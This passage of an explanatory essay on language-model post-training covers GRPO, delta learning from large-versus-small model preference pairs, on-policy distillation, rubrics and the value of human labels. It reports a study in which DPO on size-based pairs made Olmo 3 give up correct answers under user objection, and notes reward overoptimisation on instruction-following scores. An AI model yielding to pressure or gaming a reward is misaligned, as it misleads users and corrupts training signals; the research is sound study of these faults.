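That last stage uses a variant of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy answers each prompt several times, and the training signal for each answer is its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts at a maths problem are right, each right attempt gets $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25$. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every signal is zero and training skips the problem. The group average replaces the network that predicts scores in PPO.

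Ai2 also dropped the KL penalty, which InstructGPT had needed to prevent overoptimisation, and reports no harm from removing it. A program that runs test cases has fewer errors for a policy to exploit than a learned reward model. Overoptimisation still appeared when Ai2 trained an early version only on precise instructions, such as a required number of paragraphs. Its instruction-following scores rose while its general chat scores fell. Mixing in chat prompts graded by Qwen3 32B kept both high.

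### Learning from the difference between two models

Ai2 first tried to create its preference data by updating UltraFeedback's method with a better judge and stronger models to write the answers. The results were no better than with its old data. The researchers suspected that all the answers were now so good that the preferred and rejected ones hardly differed, so they made the rejected answers worse. The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks for a 7-billion-parameter model under development.

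| Preference pairs for DPO | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Ai2's data for the previous Olmo model | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and stronger answering models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models added | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B's answer over Qwen3 0.6B's, with no judge | 57.6 |
| The last two kinds combined | 60.4 |

Pairing a large model's answer with a very small model's worked as well as the best pairs labeled by a judge, without needing a model to read the answers. ALMoST had already ranked answers by model size in 2023, but ranking by size needed much less filtering with modern models.

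The combination is probably not as good as it looks, because most of its lead comes from one benchmark, BigBenchHard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It scored 66.9 there, while either kind of pair alone scored about 50. Without that benchmark, its lead over the size-based pairs shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.0. All these comparisons are between kinds of synthetic data, so they don't show what human labels would have added.

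The idea behind the size-based pairs comes from Geng and colleagues, who call it delta learning. They proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when both are worse than its own. They first tested this on the number of bold headings in an answer, which is easy to count. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model used 5.9 on average.

| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
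| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three headings in both answers | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards writing three headings, as one would expect from imitation. DPO trained it to prefer more headings, and it turned nearly every word into a heading, far more than in any example it was trained on.

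The same thing happened when the preference was for general quality. Geng and colleagues took the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B and replaced the official preference data with pairs of answers from two Qwen 2.5 models, always marking the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The 3-billion-parameter model was no stronger than the one being trained. The trained model matched the official Tülu 3 on 11 benchmarks, without GPT-4o's labels and with about 6% of the computation for generating answers.

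A short calculation shows what such pairs teach. Suppose that model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one, with probabilities $p_C$ and $p_R$. Given a pair $y_1$ and $y_2$, the probability that $y_1$ is the preferred answer is

$$\frac{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)}{p_C(y_1)\,p_R(y_2)+p_C(y_2)\,p_R(y_1)} = \sigma\big(r(y_1)-r(y_2)\big), \qquad r(y)=\log\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

This has the form of the Bradley-Terry model, with $r$ as the reward. An answer that $C$ is three times as likely as $R$ to write has a reward of $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. The formula doesn't depend on the student's ability, so the reward can keep improving the student beyond the level of both teachers.

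For Think, the preferred answers came from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, which averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks. The model being trained averaged 70.3 after SFT. Further SFT on Qwen's answers lowered that average to 64.5, but using DPO to train the model to prefer those answers to the 0.6B model's raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Ai2 suspects that the further SFT hurt because Qwen's answers were weaker than the demonstrations the model had already learned from. Sharma and colleagues had found in early 2024 that the preference stage added little after SFT on a strong teacher's demonstrations, but here it added 2.6 points.

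### The habits that come with the difference

The reward in the formula covers everything that distinguishes the stronger model's answers, including its faults. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies one such fault, giving up a correct answer because the user objects. The researchers asked models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model could answer. After each correct answer, the user objected, and the researchers counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. They used 11 objections, such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake".

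The SFT version of Olmo 3 7B gave in 12% of the time. After DPO it gave in 32% of the time, and reinforcement learning left that rate about the same. The size-based pairs caused most of the increase. Training on them alone produced a rate of 35%, while the GPT-judged pairs alone produced less than half of the full dataset's increase. When the researchers swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, the rate dropped to 0.6%.

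Larger models often give in more readily. Qwen3 32B did so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 further models with different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates, which corresponds to $r$ in the formula, accounted for 76% of the variation in the students' rates.

Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 of those, none of which shows sycophancy. The researchers tried to find and remove the examples responsible, but removing up to 60,000 had little effect because the signal was spread thinly over the whole dataset. As in subliminal learning, inspecting answers one at a time would reveal almost nothing to filter out.

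The labelling method made a large difference on another model. Tülu 3's official preference data, judged by GPT-4o, slightly lowered the rate. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the answers to the same prompts with the two Qwen3 models, the rate more than doubled. A judge that picks from many models is less likely to reward one model's habits every time. The experiment had no human labels, and people can reward agreement too, so it does not show that human labels would have prevented the problem. It does illustrate what Lambert means by the low noise and high bias of synthetic preference data, because the size-based labels are perfectly consistent and pass on the same habit consistently.

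### A teacher for every token

Since Olmo 3, several developers have changed the third stage more thoroughly. They use on-policy distillation, the method described earlier in which a teacher scores every token of the student's own answer. The objective behind those scores is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s,\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)}\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)$$

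where $s$ is the prompt, $a$ is the student's answer, $s_t$ is the prompt together with the answer so far, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The important part is $a\sim\pi_\theta$, which means that the student wrote the text on which the two models are compared.

SFT on a teacher's answers trains the student only on the teacher's text, so the student learns only to continue good answers. When it makes a mistake, it has to continue from a kind of text that was missing from its training, which makes another mistake more likely. In a classic analysis of imitation learning, a learner that errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step can accumulate a total loss that grows with $\epsilon L^2$ over $L$ steps. If the teacher also corrects the learner in the situations its own errors lead to, the growth can fall to $\epsilon L$, which is a factor of 1,000 for an answer of 1,000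 tokens. Lambert warns that the analysis applies to language models only as an analogy, since they predict probabilities over tokens rather than choose single actions.

The method often requires teacher and student to divide text into the same tokens, which limits the choice of teacher. Self-distillation avoids this by using one model as both teacher and student. The software company Cursor used it for its coding model Composer 2.5. A judging step inserted a hint wherever the model had made a common error, and the model then learned to make the same predictions without the hint as it had made with it.

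In the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) describes how this has changed whole recipes. Developers now train several specialists from one SFT model, for example one for maths and another for coding, then distil them all into a single student. Xiaomi introduced this approach with MiMo-V2-Flash, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra also use it. Developers train the specialists with older methods that use reward models and answer checks, so any human labels in those methods still influence the student through a teacher.

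Distillation from a larger model in the same family may improve a model's knowledge. Qwen3 8B scored 85.4 on MMLU and 57.7 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, compared with 77.8 and 46.2 for Olmo 3 Think 7B. Ai2 attributes the knowledge gap mainly to Qwen's distillation from its largest model. However, the two models also differ in size and pretraining data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distillation, or of on-policy distillation in particular.

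### Written criteria for each prompt

Answer checks work for maths and code but not for requests such as planning a museum exhibit. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to these requests by splitting the judge's task into small questions. In one example that Lambert reprints, a curator asks for five obscure artefacts, each from a different culture and period, for an exhibit on ancient mysteries. Five of the rubric's ten criteria are hard rules, such as naming exactly five artefacts, and the other five are general principles, such as leaving out irrelevant detail.

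A model usually writes the rubric. One set of instructions for science questions requires 7 to 20 criteria with weights from 1 to 5, and negative weights for common mistakes. For a physics question about energy in a closed system, a rubric with invented weights might give 5 points for stating that total energy stays the same, 3 for working out the values, 1 for an example, and −1 for failing to mention that the calculation ignores friction. An answer that states the law and works out the values, but gives no example and doesn't mention friction, gets $5+3-1=7$ of 9 possible points. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely, as it did with InstructGPT's reward model.

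Lambert considers it established that training with rubrics meaningfully improves scientific reasoning and factuality. But rubrics still require outside knowledge. The instructions for science questions give the rubric writer an ideal answer to work from, and a rubric written without one can only test what its author already knows.

### Human labels where models go wrong

A developer who wants some human labels has to decide where to use them. Mixing human and synthetic data at random mostly failed in the dollar-matched comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* was more selective, keeping 26 million of 40 million preference pairs from public sources.

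The process begins with a small set of pairs that people have checked. The system tests a reward model, trained on labels from language models, against the human labels. For each pair the reward model gets wrong, the system retrieves eight similar unlabelled pairs. For each pair it gets right, the system retrieves $8(1-p)$, rounded up, where $p$ is the probability the reward model gave to the correct answer. With $p = 0.7$, it retrieves three. A group of language models then labels the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. After eight rounds, the reward model and the language models sort the remaining millions of pairs without further human work.

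The researchers compared ways of labelling in the first round, using the reward model's average score on a set of benchmarks:

- Language models working without human examples raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance.
- Human labelling raised it by 2.3 points over the starting reward model.
- Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs improved their labelling by 0.9 points.

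A second experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with.

| What annotators could use | Reward model's score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 |
| The same, plus model-written notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Annotators who only read the answers and chose one added 0.4 points. Even that gain is uncertain, because the same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, and reward models trained on the three sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The gain was larger when annotators looked up facts and had code run before they decided. They could consult an AI assistant but not leave the decision to it. The valuable data here were checked judgements that people and models produced together, whereas InstructGPT's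 contractors had mostly worked without such help.

More data did not make up for poor labels. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the first reward model, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. These scores are for the reward models, not for policies trained with them.

Lambert describes a related approach, in which a system sends difficult comparisons to people and most of the rest to a model. Early studies that found AI feedback sufficient tested only chat. Lambert reports that later work did best with this split on broader evaluations that include reasoning. The split also saves money. Lambert puts the price of a human preference label in 2026 at $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and that of a model's label at less than a cent, so human labels are worth buying only where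 the model is likely to be wrong.

### What laboratories pay people for

Academic comparisons often find that model labels are as good as human ones, as Google's did for summaries and helpful dialogue. *ALMA* (2024) reports a similar result for a whole recipe. Using less than 1% of the usual human annotation, it trained the Llama 3 base model over 11 rounds, mostly on data the model generated itself. The trained model came close to Meta's Llama 3 Instruct on chat benchmarks, but the main measure was a reward model's score rather than human judgment.

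The industry has behaved as if human labels were worth much more. In a 2024 post on the blog Interconnects, Lambert estimated that Meta spent at least $10–20 million on preference data for Llama 3.1. By then, models were writing most demonstrations, and preference labels were the main human data left. Thomas Scialom, who led alignment for Llama 3, said he would spend his entire alignment data budget on preference labels. Lambert added that Nemotron-4, which had replaced most of this data with synthetic data, was not generally considered as good.

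Lambert still holds that leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. This view deserves some weight, because Lambert worked on Zephyr, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which all relied on model labels, and has no obvious reason to understate the value of such labels. But the laboratories' data is private, so outsiders can't test whether it is worth its cost. The two views may also concern different things. Academic studies compare average scores, using whatever human data is public, some of it years old. A company with a popular product may care more about a particular tone or a rare fault, which barely affects an average score. Lambert suggests finer control over products and over a model's personality as possible reasons to keep human labels, but notes that nobody has studied either.

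At least one leading laboratory, OpenAI, still pays for this work on a large scale. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a September 2026 article for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) cites an internal document stating that the company's projects can involve more than ten thousand contractors, compared with about 40 for InstructGPT. In one project, hundreds of contractors read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and rate and criticise its answers. Part of their job is to check the answers for excessive sycophancy, a fault that Olmo 3 picked up from its synthetic preference pairs.

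The article is mainly about contractors who lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One told Cox that this happens "all the time". Mercor, which supplies some of the contractors, said it hires them for their expertise and judgement and removes anyone it finds using AI for a task. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which the instructions call unreliable.

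Such a ban suggests that OpenAI does not consider a model's judgement an adequate substitute for a person's. It also shows how hard human data has become to buy. If a contractor secretly asks a chatbot, the buyer pays the human price for a synthetic label with the systematic bias they wanted to avoid. Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.
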